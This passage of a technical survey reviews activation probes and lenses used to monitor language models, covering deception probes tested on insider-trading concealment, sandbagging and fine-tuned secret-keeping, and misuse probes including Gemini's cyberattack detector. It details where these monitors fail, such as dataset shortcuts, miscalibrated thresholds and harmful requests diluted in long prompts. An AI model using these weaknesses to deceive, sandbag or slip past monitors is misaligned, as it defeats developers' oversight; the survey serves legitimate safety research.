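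Another of Dalton's experiments bears on whether such reuse is reasonable. It took activations from one version of the model working on a sum with a carry, such as the 1 carried from the units column in 47 + 38, and put them into another version working on a matched sum without the carry. It also did the reverse. If the two versions encode carries differently, the receiving model should respond less to the other version's activations than to its own.

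At layer 27 of 32, the swap raised the log-probability of the expected digit relative to the original digit by 0.27 to 0.29 when the activations came from the same version that received them. When they passed between the first and third versions, the increase was 0.21 to 0.38. The later layers, which a lens approximates, therefore seemed to use either version's activations about equally well. But only 15 pairs of problems were usable, and a more controlled test on 64 pairs found almost no effect of the swap even within one version. The result also provides little evidence about early layers, where a lens has to approximate more of the model.

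In the same study, probe accuracy depended more on the place in the text than on the stage of training. At the end of the prompt, probes for the incoming carry were 71 percent accurate on the first version and 74 percent on the third. Two-thirds of the way through the model's written reasoning, accuracy fell to 57 and 61 percent, while always guessing the more common answer would have scored 57 percent. Dalton fitted separate probes at each place, so moving a probe from one place to another did not cause the drop. The results suggest that a tool's accuracy on prompts is a poor guide to its accuracy on a model's reasoning, which makes up much of an agent's record.

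### The GPT-2 replication

In the independent GPT-2 test, a Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers, measured mainly by how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The Jacobian lens was also weak at next-token prediction on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two results largely agree, so the GPT-2 test is weak evidence that the method depends heavily on Anthropic's models or data.

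More surprisingly, the Jacobian lens was also worse on the second measure, predicting tokens a few positions further ahead, although it is designed to include effects on later positions. Refitting on 150 sequences instead of 30 made little difference, so the small sample is probably not the main reason. On GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, the Jacobian lens again did worse at nearly every layer.

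Much of this may be because the models tested were small and old. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, which leaves less for a fitted lens to correct. The test also did not cover unspoken intermediate concepts, where the Jacobian lens did best on Claude, and it did not compare different sources of fitting text.

It did find that the choice of token positions mattered. Leaving out the first 16 tokens of each fitting sequence improved the average rank of the correct token in early layers from 8,320 to 1,937, and leaving out the first 32 improved it to 408. Anthropic's researchers saw no meaningful improvement from a similar change, so the effect of such settings can differ greatly between models.

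A further variant, which kept only the largest 1 percent of the lens's entries, appeared to beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But it produced only nine different top tokens across the 60 prompts, all common filler such as commas. A lens can score well on average rank by favouring frequent tokens, so checking the top tokens is useful too.

### The missing comparison

No study seems to have fitted the same kind of lens to one model on web text, on chat and on agent records, and then read all three kinds of text with each lens. The results could be expressed as a transfer penalty. For a lens fitted on text $A$ and read on text $B$, it is

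$$T_{A\to B}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim B}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_x\,\|\,q^{A}_x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim B}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_x\,\|\,q^{B}_x)\big]$$

where $q^A$ and $q^B$ are the predictions of the lenses fitted on $A$ and $B$. Three kinds of text give six penalties. With equal token counts and two lenses per kind of text, fitted on separate samples, researchers could also see how much of each penalty is noise.

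A lens fitted on web text could have a low average penalty on agent records and still be unreliable for a safety monitor. These records contain web pages, code, tool output and the model's own reasoning, separated by control tokens. The lens could do well on the web pages, which may be most of the tokens, and badly where the model selects its next action. Evaluators would have to measure the penalty separately for each kind of token and also compare the top words.

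## Deception probes and the prompts they are trained on

Fitting a tuned lens requires no labels, but a deception probe needs examples of the same model lying and being honest. These are hard to collect because chat models seldom lie in ordinary use, and a false answer is a lie only if the model also represents the truth. Researchers therefore usually instruct a model to be honest or dishonest and label its activations accordingly. The wording of the instructions then becomes part of the fitting data, and a probe may learn to recognise the instructions instead of the lies.

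### The Apollo probes

The best-known probes of this kind come from Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues described them in 2025 in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They used Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model, and short factual statements. The fitting data pairs each statement with two system prompts, which are instructions placed before a conversation. One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other tells it to pretend to be a dishonest person.

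The researchers insert the statements as though the model had written them, and cut them off early, for example after "The blue whale is the". Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that such a fragment is not yet true or false. Its words are also the same under both prompts, so any difference between the two sets of activations must come from the prompt. The probe is a logistic regression on these activations.

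The test scenarios were much more realistic, and the model wrote its own replies in them. In one, it played a stock trader and concealed that it had acted on inside information. In another, it sandbagged, deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), the Apollo team also tried the difference of means and SAE features, but logistic regression was best at telling deceptive replies from text unrelated to deception.

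The probes had AUROCs above 0.96 on tests such as insider trading and sandbagging. The team set the threshold so that the probes flagged 1 percent of replies to ordinary instructions from Alpaca. At that threshold, the team reported that the probes caught at least 96 percent of deceptive replies.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute could reproduce this performance only by following the released code, which appears to differ from the original paper. The original paper describes averaging the score over each reply and choosing the threshold that 1 percent of replies exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens of all the replies and chose the threshold that 1 percent of tokens exceed. When Cooney and colleagues followed the paper's description, the detection rate on a roleplaying test fell from 96 to 73.2 percent.

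Pooling tokens across replies can make a probe look better than it is. Suppose that 98 harmless replies of 500 tokens each score 0 on every token, and two harmless replies of 5 tokens each score 10 on every token. Only 10 of the 49,010 tokens score above 0, so a threshold just above 0 flags well below 1 percent of tokens but 2 percent of replies.

Even a correctly set threshold controls the false positive rate only on text similar to Alpaca. Natarajan and colleagues found that a probe trained on Apollo's default prompts flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

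### What the choice of instruction pair explains

Natarajan and colleagues then tested which training choices matter most. They used Claude to write 57 pairs of honest and dishonest prompts. Sixteen pairs target specific types of deception from a published taxonomy, such as bluffing, concealment or partial truth. Seven are controls for innocent behaviour such as joking, and the other 34 rephrase the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty. They fitted 2,000 probes, mainly on Gemma 2 9B, with different combinations of prompt pair, facts, layer and token positions, and scored each probe on 150 examples from three deception test sets.

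An analysis of variance divides the differences in AUROC among these choices. If $a_i$ is the AUROC of probe $i$ and $\bar a$ is the overall mean, the share that the prompt pair explains is

$$\eta^2=\frac{\sum_g n_g(\bar a_g-\bar a)^2}{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}$$

where $\bar a_g$ is the mean AUROC of the $n_g$ probes that used pair $g$. The share is 1 if all probes with the same pair do equally well, whatever their other settings.

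| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Token positions | 0.6% | 0.3% |

A simplified account of the activations helps explain why the facts matter so little. Suppose that the activation for prompt $p$ and fact $f$ is the sum of a prompt part, a fact part and an interaction:

$$h(p,f)=u(p)+v(f)+e(p,f)$$

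Every fact occurs under both prompts, so $v(f)$ cancels in the difference of means:

$$\theta = u(\text{dishonest})-u(\text{honest})+\text{average difference in } e$$

New facts can change this direction only through the interaction. Natarajan and colleagues used logistic regression, for which the cancellation is not exact, but the balanced design has a similar effect.

The percentages also depend on the options in the sweep. On Gemma it covered only three layers, and nearly all the sets of facts were short statements, while the prompts varied widely. Replacing the facts with long conversations might well have given the text of the replies a larger share. The 70.6 percent therefore applies to instruction-pair probes and does not show that the rest of the fitting text never matters.

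Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes detect the intention to deceive rather than the content of a statement. One of their examples suggests that the default pair captures something less specific. Prompted to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, Gemma truthfully answered a question about the 737 MAX. The default probe flagged the answer as deceptive, but a probe built from prompts about overt lies did not. The researchers suggest that the default probe may respond to telling the truth in a role that calls for a lie.

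### Universal and matched probes

To look for a single prompt pair that works well across datasets, Natarajan and colleagues picked the probe with the best average on held-out examples from three of their ten test sets. Its mean AUROC over all ten was 0.721, compared with 0.689 for the default pair.

They then took the best taxonomy probe for each test set separately, which raised the mean by 0.108 to 0.797. The table gives results for half of the test sets. Those marked MASK come from a benchmark that pressures models to contradict information they have learned.

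| Test set | Default pair | Best taxonomy pair |
|---|---|---|
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| MASK, doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Convincing a user of a falsehood | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Mean of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The gain of 0.108 is an upper bound because the researchers chose each best probe by its score on the same examples they report. A developer would have to choose before seeing labelled lies from deployment. The highest of many noisy scores also tends to be too high. The smallest test set has 27 lies and 27 honest replies. On a set that size, a useless probe's AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.08, so the best of 16 independent useless probes would average about 0.64.

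Luck cannot explain all of the improvement, though. On MASK's known facts, with about 200 replies, the same calculation gives about 0.57 for the best useless probe, well below 0.697. Part of the gain on that set arises because the default probe scored honest replies higher than lies, so reversing its direction alone would have given 0.626.

Natarajan and colleagues also split each test set in half and chose the taxonomy probe that performed best on one half. That probe also ranked first on the other half in 45 percent of trials, compared with 6 percent by chance. The rankings are therefore fairly stable, but choosing a probe this way still requires labelled lies from the target data.

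Their synthetic test removes that requirement. For each of the 16 types of deception, they generated a dataset by prompting the model either to deceive in that way or to avoid doing so, with different wording from the training prompts. The matched probe ranked among the top three of 16 probes on its own type in 8 of 16 cases, compared with an average of three cases if the rankings were random. It beat the default pair in 12 cases.

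Knowing the type of deception in advance therefore helps to choose a probe. It is less clear how much of the 0.108 a developer could obtain this way, because the lies were again instructed, each dataset contained a single known type, and some types were easy for many of the probes. The 16 probes also overlap a good deal. The scores of six, including those for evasion, exaggeration and forgery, had an average correlation of about 0.85, so a monitor would probably need far fewer than 16.

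### Instructed, spontaneous and trained lies

Apollo's fitting data is off-policy, since the model did not write the statements. It also relies on instructions to deceive, which a deployed model that deceives its user often won't have. Several experiments in 2026 help separate the effects of these two differences.

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, kept the replies on-policy and varied the reason for lying. Llama 3.1 70B answered questions about scenarios that contained a known fact. Some prompts told the model to be honest or to deceive, and others only gave it an incentive to deceive. A judge model labelled the replies in the incentive scenarios, which Luikham calls spontaneous. The table shows how logistic regression probes performed on the reply tokens. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest replies.

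| Fitted on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 100% | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 98.0% | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 93.4% | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 89.3% | 0.918 |

Spontaneous examples are better data for fitting probes here, even for catching instructed lies. Perfect performance on instructed lies also did not predict the drop on spontaneous ones. The last row shows the best result among several token positions, which required fitting the probe on the last token of the prompt. Probes that also had to classify the type of deception transferred much worse. When fitted on instructed examples, they recognised only 16 percent of spontaneous fabrications and 39 percent of omissions.

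Luikham suggests that spontaneous lies leave subtler traces, so a probe that can detect them can also detect more obvious lies. The noisier labels may also have kept the probe from fitting quirks of the setting. The directions for the two kinds of lie had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, far above chance, which is consistent with the directions sharing a component while each also has a large part specific to its setting.

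Fitting data written by the monitored model can still depend on an instruction to lie. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) fitted detectors to off-policy replies, written by people or other models, and to replies meant to be on-policy, which the monitored model wrote. To get the second kind, they prompted the model for a truthful and a deceptive answer to the same question and used a judge model to discard failed attempts. They acknowledge that these replies are closer in style to the model's own writing but not strictly on-policy, because a prompt asked for the lies. Their detectors were also sensitive to differences between the fitting data and the replies being classified, which could make the false positive rate impractically high.

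A detector trained on replies from several models may learn to recognise which model wrote a reply instead of whether the reply is deceptive. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues found this in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, where they tried to detect sandbagging from embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text. Their detectors caught 89 percent of cases when the test mixed several models, but only 2 percent when the honest and deceptive texts came from the same model. These detectors read text and not the monitored model's activations, but an activation probe could take the same shortcut if one model supplied most of the lies and another most of the honest replies.

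Training can also teach a model to lie. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 models to hold a secret and deny it. The secrets included a belief about the user's gender and a policy of doing badly at mathematics. The models' written reasoning mentioned the secret, which is some evidence that they knew they were lying. An Apollo-style probe had an AUROC of 0.91 on lies the original models were prompted to tell and 0.75 on the lies the fine-tuned models were trained to tell.

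Balanced accuracy fell further, from 0.85 to 0.52, which is close to guessing. The probe could still somewhat rank lies above honest replies, but the threshold from Alpaca no longer separated them.

The Apollo-style probe did no better when Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary model the gender secret in a system prompt (AUROC 0.68), so training was not the only cause of its poor performance. A second probe, fitted on the model's answers to the question "did you lie in the last message?", had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted secret but a median of 0.65 across all the trained lies. The Apollo-style probe apparently could not reliably detect this kind of lie, while the second probe had trouble mainly with the effects of fine-tuning.

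### New kinds of lie

On-policy data does not guarantee transfer to new kinds of lie. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 model replies, labelled by whether the model contradicted its own earlier answer under pressure, and fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to detect when they had lied. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, so these detectors have much more freedom to fit the data than a linear probe. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on others.

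Surface similarity predicted transfer better than the researchers' categories did. Training on cases where a model claimed it could not read pictures made of text characters helped probes detect deliberately bad chess, which also involves feigned inability. Training on factual lies did not help with roleplay. Some of the failure to transfer may come from the labels, since a judge model changed about a quarter of them in a final check.

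In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B. They built sets of true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe fitted on any one type worked well on the other four. But these probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model drops its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise.

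They did equally badly on a set that used Apollo's "dishonest person" prompt. The researchers labelled true statements as the lies in this set, because a user who has asked for dishonesty expects false statements. A probe fitted on it had an AUROC of 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, so it usually scored the true ones as more deceptive. This fits the Boeing example, where the default probe may have reacted to a reply that broke with its role.

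The next table puts these losses side by side. The models and detectors differ, so only large differences between rows mean much.

| Change in the test data | Detector | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed to spontaneous lies (Luikham) | Linear probe | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Prompted to trained lies (Cooney and colleagues) | Apollo-style probe | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Familiar to unfamiliar types of lie (Hopkins and colleagues) | Fine-tuned Gemma 3 | 0.95 | 0.70–0.75 |
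| Plain statements to sycophantic lies (Ying and colleagues) | Linear probe | above 0.95 | about 0.55 |

Probe performance seems to drop more when the kind of lie changes than when lies go from instructed to spontaneous within similar scenarios. The trained lies in the second row also differed in kind from the prompted ones, which may explain much of the drop in that row.

Ying and colleagues then fitted one linear probe on all their domains together, and it did about as well on each domain as the best individual probe. So a single direction works for all of these domains, but fitting on one domain does not find it. Because the joint probe was fitted on examples from every domain, its success does not show that it would detect a type of lie missing from its fitting data.

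The researchers could predict transfer almost perfectly from a measure of similarity between two probes, $w_A$ and $w_B$:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations in the test data. This similarity explained 98 percent of the variation in AUROC across pairs of datasets, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine. The formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If probe $B$ was fitted on the test domain and ranks its examples almost perfectly, a probe with closely correlated scores must also rank them well. Fitting $w_B$ requires labelled data from the new domain, so researchers can use the measure to explain a failure but not to predict one before they have those labels.

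How well a probe transfers between types of lie also depends on the model's training. Probes fitted on other truth types had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70B model, compared with 0.62 in the chat version. Updating a chat model could therefore reduce transfer even if the probe's fitting data stays the same.

### Generalisation as subspace selection

If a general direction exists but ordinary fitting misses it, limiting the directions available to the probe might help. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, where "OOD" (out-of-distribution) means unlike the fitting data. They fitted probes on the Apollo team's roleplaying scenarios and tested them on three other Apollo sets: the trader's report to a manager, a follow-up in which the trader confirms or denies using inside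 information, and sandbagging.

Their method starts with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the fitting activations vary most, each at right angles to the others. Yoo and Skapars kept the top 100 directions, $u_1$ to $u_{100}$, and fitted probes that could use only a subset $S$ of them:

$$\text{score}_S(h)=b+\sum_{i\in S} w_i\,(u_i\cdot h)$$

The weights $w_i$ and offset $b$ always come from the roleplaying data, and only $S$ changes. In the earlier two-coordinate example, a good $S$ would leave out the format coordinate.

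An ordinary probe on the full activations had an AUROC of 0.874 on the follow-up question, 0.706 on the trader's report and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes that used only the 100 components but were fitted on the test domains reached at least 0.869 on all three, so the components contained enough information to do better.

Yoo and Skapars used a greedy search to find the best subset of components. The search starts with no components, tries adding each of the 100, refits the weights on the roleplaying data and keeps the component that most improves AUROC on labelled target examples. It repeats this until no addition raises AUROC by more than 0.001. On target examples not used in the search, subsets of 8 to 15 components performed almost as well as probes fitted on the target data. The search needs target labels, so its result is an upper bound, like Natarajan's best match for each test set.

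A second method needs no target data. For each component, a language model read the eight roleplaying examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described the contrast between them and rated how well that contrast would generalise. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components with the highest observed rating in each of two runs.

| Components available to the probe | Trader's report | Sandbagging |
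|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Chosen by greedy search | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The language model's choice closed 78 percent of the gap to the greedy result on the trader's report, but only 25 percent on sandbagging. Taking the 19 components with the most variance did clearly worse on both.

Yoo and Skapars conclude that a probe fails outside its fitting data because it gives large weights to surface features of that data. When they kept only the components with the largest weights in the roleplaying probe, it transferred about as poorly as the full probe. The useful components seemed to express the contrast between lying and honesty more abstractly.

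Choosing the components that best separate lies from honest replies in the target data was also unreliable, and on sandbagging it gave an AUROC below 0.5. One possible reason is that a component can separate the classes in both datasets but in opposite directions. Its weight comes from the roleplaying data, so it pushes the target scores the wrong way.

The language model's selection resembles Sam Marks's proposal to let people choose which SAE features a probe may use. The results are promising, but they come from one layer of one small model and one source dataset. Sandbagging, the least familiar target, also improved the least. A selection based only on roleplaying examples cannot add a direction that hardly varies among them.

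### One broad probe or several matched ones

Natarajan and colleagues recommend that developers first decide which kinds of deception worry them, then build and test a probe for each. The results on unfamiliar lies give this advice some support. When Hopkins and colleagues combined datasets to make their training data more varied, transfer to new types of lie did not improve. Cooney and colleagues fitted an Apollo-style probe on Natarajan's more varied data and tested it on 31 models. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81, though accuracy rose on some models.

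The strongest evidence for a single broad probe comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the safety research organisation FAR.AI. The researchers assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data, including games, pressured answers and misreported tool results. They labelled each transcript by whether it contains a statement that the model should know to be false. In most transcripts, the assistant is asked a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and replies yes or no. Both replies occur after both honest and dishonest answers, so, as with Apollo's identical facts, the wording alone does not give the label away.

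Almost all of this data is off-policy for the monitored models, yet the probes transferred well to text those models wrote themselves. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on agents that secretly pursued a second task. Performance kept improving as the training set grew to its full size of about 153,000 transcripts. Some of the probes were small neural networks that combine many layers and tokens, but on most of the larger models, simpler probes scored within 0.05 of them. Much of the success therefore seems to come from the data.

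These agents had instructions to pursue the second task, so the result covers on-policy behaviour but not spontaneous deception. Another test comes closer to spontaneous deception by using Chinese models, which sometimes give false answers to politically sensitive questions without any instruction to lie. On every model except the smallest, all four types of probe separated clearly false from clearly truthful answers with an AUROC of at least 0.98. The researchers left out answers without a confident label from their judge model, which probably made the task easier.

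The probes also did well on most of the fine-tuned models with secrets, several of which came from Cooney and colleagues. The probes' median AUROC was 0.908, but simply comparing the model's own probabilities of admitting and denying a lie scored 0.913, so the probes added little in that setting.

The two sides tested different things. Natarajan's universal probe used the best single prompt pair with short facts, so its gain of only 0.032 is weak evidence about a probe fitted on many kinds of conversation. Cooney and colleagues refitted a probe with more varied prompts but otherwise kept Apollo's recipe. The FAR.AI data adds many formats and far more examples. It is unclear how much of its success comes from variety and how much from quantity, because the smaller training sets in the scaling test also drew equally on all 28 families.

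Ying and colleagues found some directions that work across all domains and others that work for only one, which suggests that both sides are partly right. They recommend fitting probes on the most varied data available but warn that these probes may still miss a new type of deception. Matched probes have the same weakness, because people can only build them for threats they have already thought of.

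Running many probes also raises the overall false alarm rate. If 16 independent probes each flag 1 percent of harmless replies, together they flag about 15 percent. Keeping the total at 1 percent would require limiting each probe to about 0.06 percent, and each would then miss more lies. Correlated probes share many of their false alarms, so their combined rate would be lower, but they also catch fewer additional lies.

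A developer can combine the two approaches by fitting one probe on broad data and tailoring only the question to the threat. Hollinsworth and colleagues did this by adding a question and a prewritten answer to the agent's record before reading the activations. For one set of agent tasks, they asked whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for. General questions caused false alarms on another set with longer records, so there they asked specifically about a hidden side task. The developer can change the question without new fitting data but still has to name the threat.

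## Misuse probes, from curated prompts to Gemini's production traffic

Labelled examples are much easier to find for misuse than for deception, because researchers have published many collections of harmful requests. Getting a probe to work on prompts from other sources is hard, and two papers report conflicting results. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, reported that probes trained on synthetic data generalised well to quite different conversations. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that near-perfect probes for malicious prompts failed almost completely on new datasets.

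### Matched pairs for high-stakes probes

McKenzie and colleagues wanted to detect interactions in which a model's output could lead to significant harm, whether or not the user intends it. These can include requests for medical advice. They had GPT-4o generate about 8,000 training examples, starting with pairs of situations that shared a subject area and the same kinds of people. In one pair, a teacher and students either discover that a chemical plant is dumping waste into the sea or try to revive interest in a school compost project. GPT-4o then wrote a message for each situation, keeping the two as similar as possible, including in tone, language and length. It also rated each message's stakes from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded messages with middling or low-confidence ratings.

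They also fitted a classifier to word counts alone and removed the examples with the most predictive words, such as "minor". That classifier labeled 88.9 percent of the training data correctly, so word counts still predicted most of the labels even though the messages were paired.

The probes use activations from layer 31 of Llama 3.3 70B. The tests used six outside datasets, including medical reports, social media posts about mental health and records of tool use, all labelled by GPT-4o. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, had a mean AUROC of 0.916, compared with 0.929 for Llama 3.3 70B prompted to classify the text. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the best probe detected 43 percent of high-stakes cases, compared with 55 percent for the best prompted or fine-tuned model.

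A classifier based on word statistics did far worse than the probe on the outside datasets, so the probe had learned more than vocabulary. Single words could still mislead it. It flagged a question about taking a food delivery out through emergency exit doors, but not the same question without the word "emergency". The probe also did worse than nearly all the language-model classifiers on the mental health posts.

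Fine-tuning the probe on as few as 32 labelled examples from the target datasets clearly improved it, and with more examples it outperformed the prompted 70B model. The synthetic data remained useful even with 256 of these examples.

### Probes that learned to recognise a dataset

Wang and colleagues built their training sets as many earlier studies had, taking up to 500 harmful prompts from one public dataset and up to 500 harmless prompts from another. They fitted a standard classifier to the last layer's activation at the last token. Its accuracy was above 98 percent on held-out prompts from the same two datasets.

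To test transfer, they trained probes on harmless prompts from Alpaca and harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, then applied the probes to three other datasets. The table shows the share of prompts the probes flagged as malicious.

| Model | Harmful training data | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
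| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | BeaverTailsEval | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | BeaverTailsEval | 12.4% | 21.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.2% | 2.5% | 6.9% |

A badly placed threshold can't explain all of this, because some probes flagged harmless Dolly prompts more often than harmful HarmBench ones. Part of the reason may be that the probes learned to treat questions as malicious. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while AdvBench and HarmBench, like much of Alpaca, consist mostly of commands. In the DeepMind experiment on Gemma 2, where the harmful requests were commands, question marks instead indicated that a request was harmless.

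Several controls suggest that the probes relied on surface patterns. A naive Bayes classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases usually scored above 95 percent on prompts from the training datasets. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace each prompt's harmful content but keep its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63 to 92 percent of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o reworded the same harmless content in a different style, the probes flagged at most 17 percent. The probes also flagged 40 to 80 percent of the safe prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as "How to kill a Python process".

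The replacement test is slightly unfair to the probes. GPT-4o was instructed to choose similar-sounding substitutes, with "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example, so some of the results may look like misspelled harmful requests, which a good probe might reasonably flag.

The information the probes needed was probably available, since three of the models classified 96.5 to 100 percent of the prompts correctly when asked directly. But a probe could classify most prompts from the training datasets without it. Activations from the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, were enough for 94 to 98 percent accuracy on those prompts.

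### Why the two results differ

The most likely explanation is the source of the two classes. When each class comes from a different dataset, any difference in style, length or grammar between them predicts the label, as the format coordinate does in the two-coordinate example. McKenzie and colleagues produced both classes with the same generator under matched instructions, which removed most of these differences.

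Other differences also favoured the high-stakes probes. They had at least eight times as much training data and used every token, whereas last-token probes did consistently badly in the same study. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the definition of the target stayed the same. The main measure was AUROC, while Wang and colleagues reported accuracy at a fixed threshold. Because the two papers differ in all these ways, comparing them cannot show how much each difference mattered.

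Later work confirms that many public datasets are too easy. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, fitted probes to several of them, and on some the probes came near their best possible score with only 32 labels. They therefore built datasets from minimal pairs, each made up of a harmful and a harmless request that share nearly all their words. One harmful request asks which printer "turns out passable twenty pound notes at home", and the harmless version replaces "twenty pound" with "stage money".

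On their truth dataset, probes needed far more labels. To get halfway from chance to the best achievable AUROC, they needed about 8,200 labels on a 0.5-billion-parameter model and 240 on a 72-billion-parameter model. The test and training examples came from the same source, so these counts measure how hard the task is without shortcuts, not how well the probes transfer. Still, they suggest that developers should be suspicious of a harm probe that is nearly perfect after a few dozen labels.

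A probe can also respond to both harm and the source of the text. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested how well two probes separated harmful from harmless prompts within one benchmark, and then how well they separated two harmless collections. One probe had an AUROC of 0.93 on the first test and 0.79 on the second. The other had 0.64 and 0.87, so it was better at recognising the source than the harm.

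This dependence on source makes thresholds unreliable. For the better harm detector, a threshold set to block 1 percent of a general instruction collection blocked 26 percent of the benchmark's harmless prompts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) likewise found that a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another. Its probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless prompts that only sounded harmful.

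Holding out a whole dataset gives a more realistic estimate of a classifier's performance than holding out random prompts. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) cites earlier work in which this lowered the AUROC of malicious-prompt classifiers by 8 to 16 points out of 100. The token position that scores best on familiar data may also yield more shortcut features. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), SAE features read at the last token had a higher average within-dataset AUROC than features read at the end of the user's message (0.904 against 0.867), but 46 percent of them were shortcut features, compared with 30 percent at the earlier position.

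To draw out information already in the model, David and Fomin added a short instruction after the user's message telling the model to classify the input, and had the probe read the activations at the end of that instruction. Across nine held-out datasets, this raised AUROC by an average of 3.8 points on Llama 3.1 8B and 3.2 on Gemma 4 12B, but only 0.6 on Qwen 3.5 9B. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign". The gain is useful but smaller than the drop probes usually show on a new dataset.

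### The data for the Gemini probes

Google DeepMind's task was harder than separating two public datasets. Its probes have to find requests for help with cyberattacks among ordinary coding questions and legitimate security work, which can look very similar. Kramár and colleagues fitted their probes to activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training set was small:

| Training data | Prompts |
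|---|---|
| Short attacks, under 10,000 tokens | 1,928 |
| Short ordinary prompts | 1,206 |
| Multi-turn attacks | 41 |
| Total | 3,175 |

The ordinary prompts combine real user traffic, stripped of personal information, with data from Gemini's training. The paper also lists two kinds of "hard negative" as training data: harmless prompts that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked, and conversations about security that never turn malicious. The breakdown by size has no separate entry for these hard negatives.

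The user traffic for training came from one Google product, and the traffic for validation and testing came from another. The ordinary validation prompts were unrelated to coding, while the ordinary test prompts were all about coding, so the chosen threshold was unlikely to suit the test data by chance.

The largest shift was in length. The standard training and validation sets contained no long prompts. The researchers made long prompts by surrounding short requests with code from public repositories, up to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful ones, the request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

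Multi-turn attacks are also hard to detect, because they begin with harmless or ambiguous questions and become malicious over several turns. A single message may not be enough to identify them. The evaluation also included two adversarial test sets, one of known jailbreaks and one from automated red teaming.

### Why pooling fails on long prompts

A probe computes a score for every token but has to give one score for the whole prompt. Suppose that 100 harmful tokens each score 4, all the others score −1, and the threshold is 0. If the prompt has $n$ tokens, the mean score is

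$$\bar s = \frac{100\times 4-(n-100)}{n} = -1+\frac{500}{n}$$

The mean is 0.25 at 400 tokens, which raises an alarm, but it falls to −0.9994 at 900,000 tokens, almost exactly the score of a harmless prompt. The harmful request is still there, but the code around it has pulled the mean down.

Attention probes weight the tokens unequally. Each token gets an attention score $a_j$ as well as its ordinary score $s_j$, and the probe computes

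$$s = \frac{\sum_j e^{a_j}s_j}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

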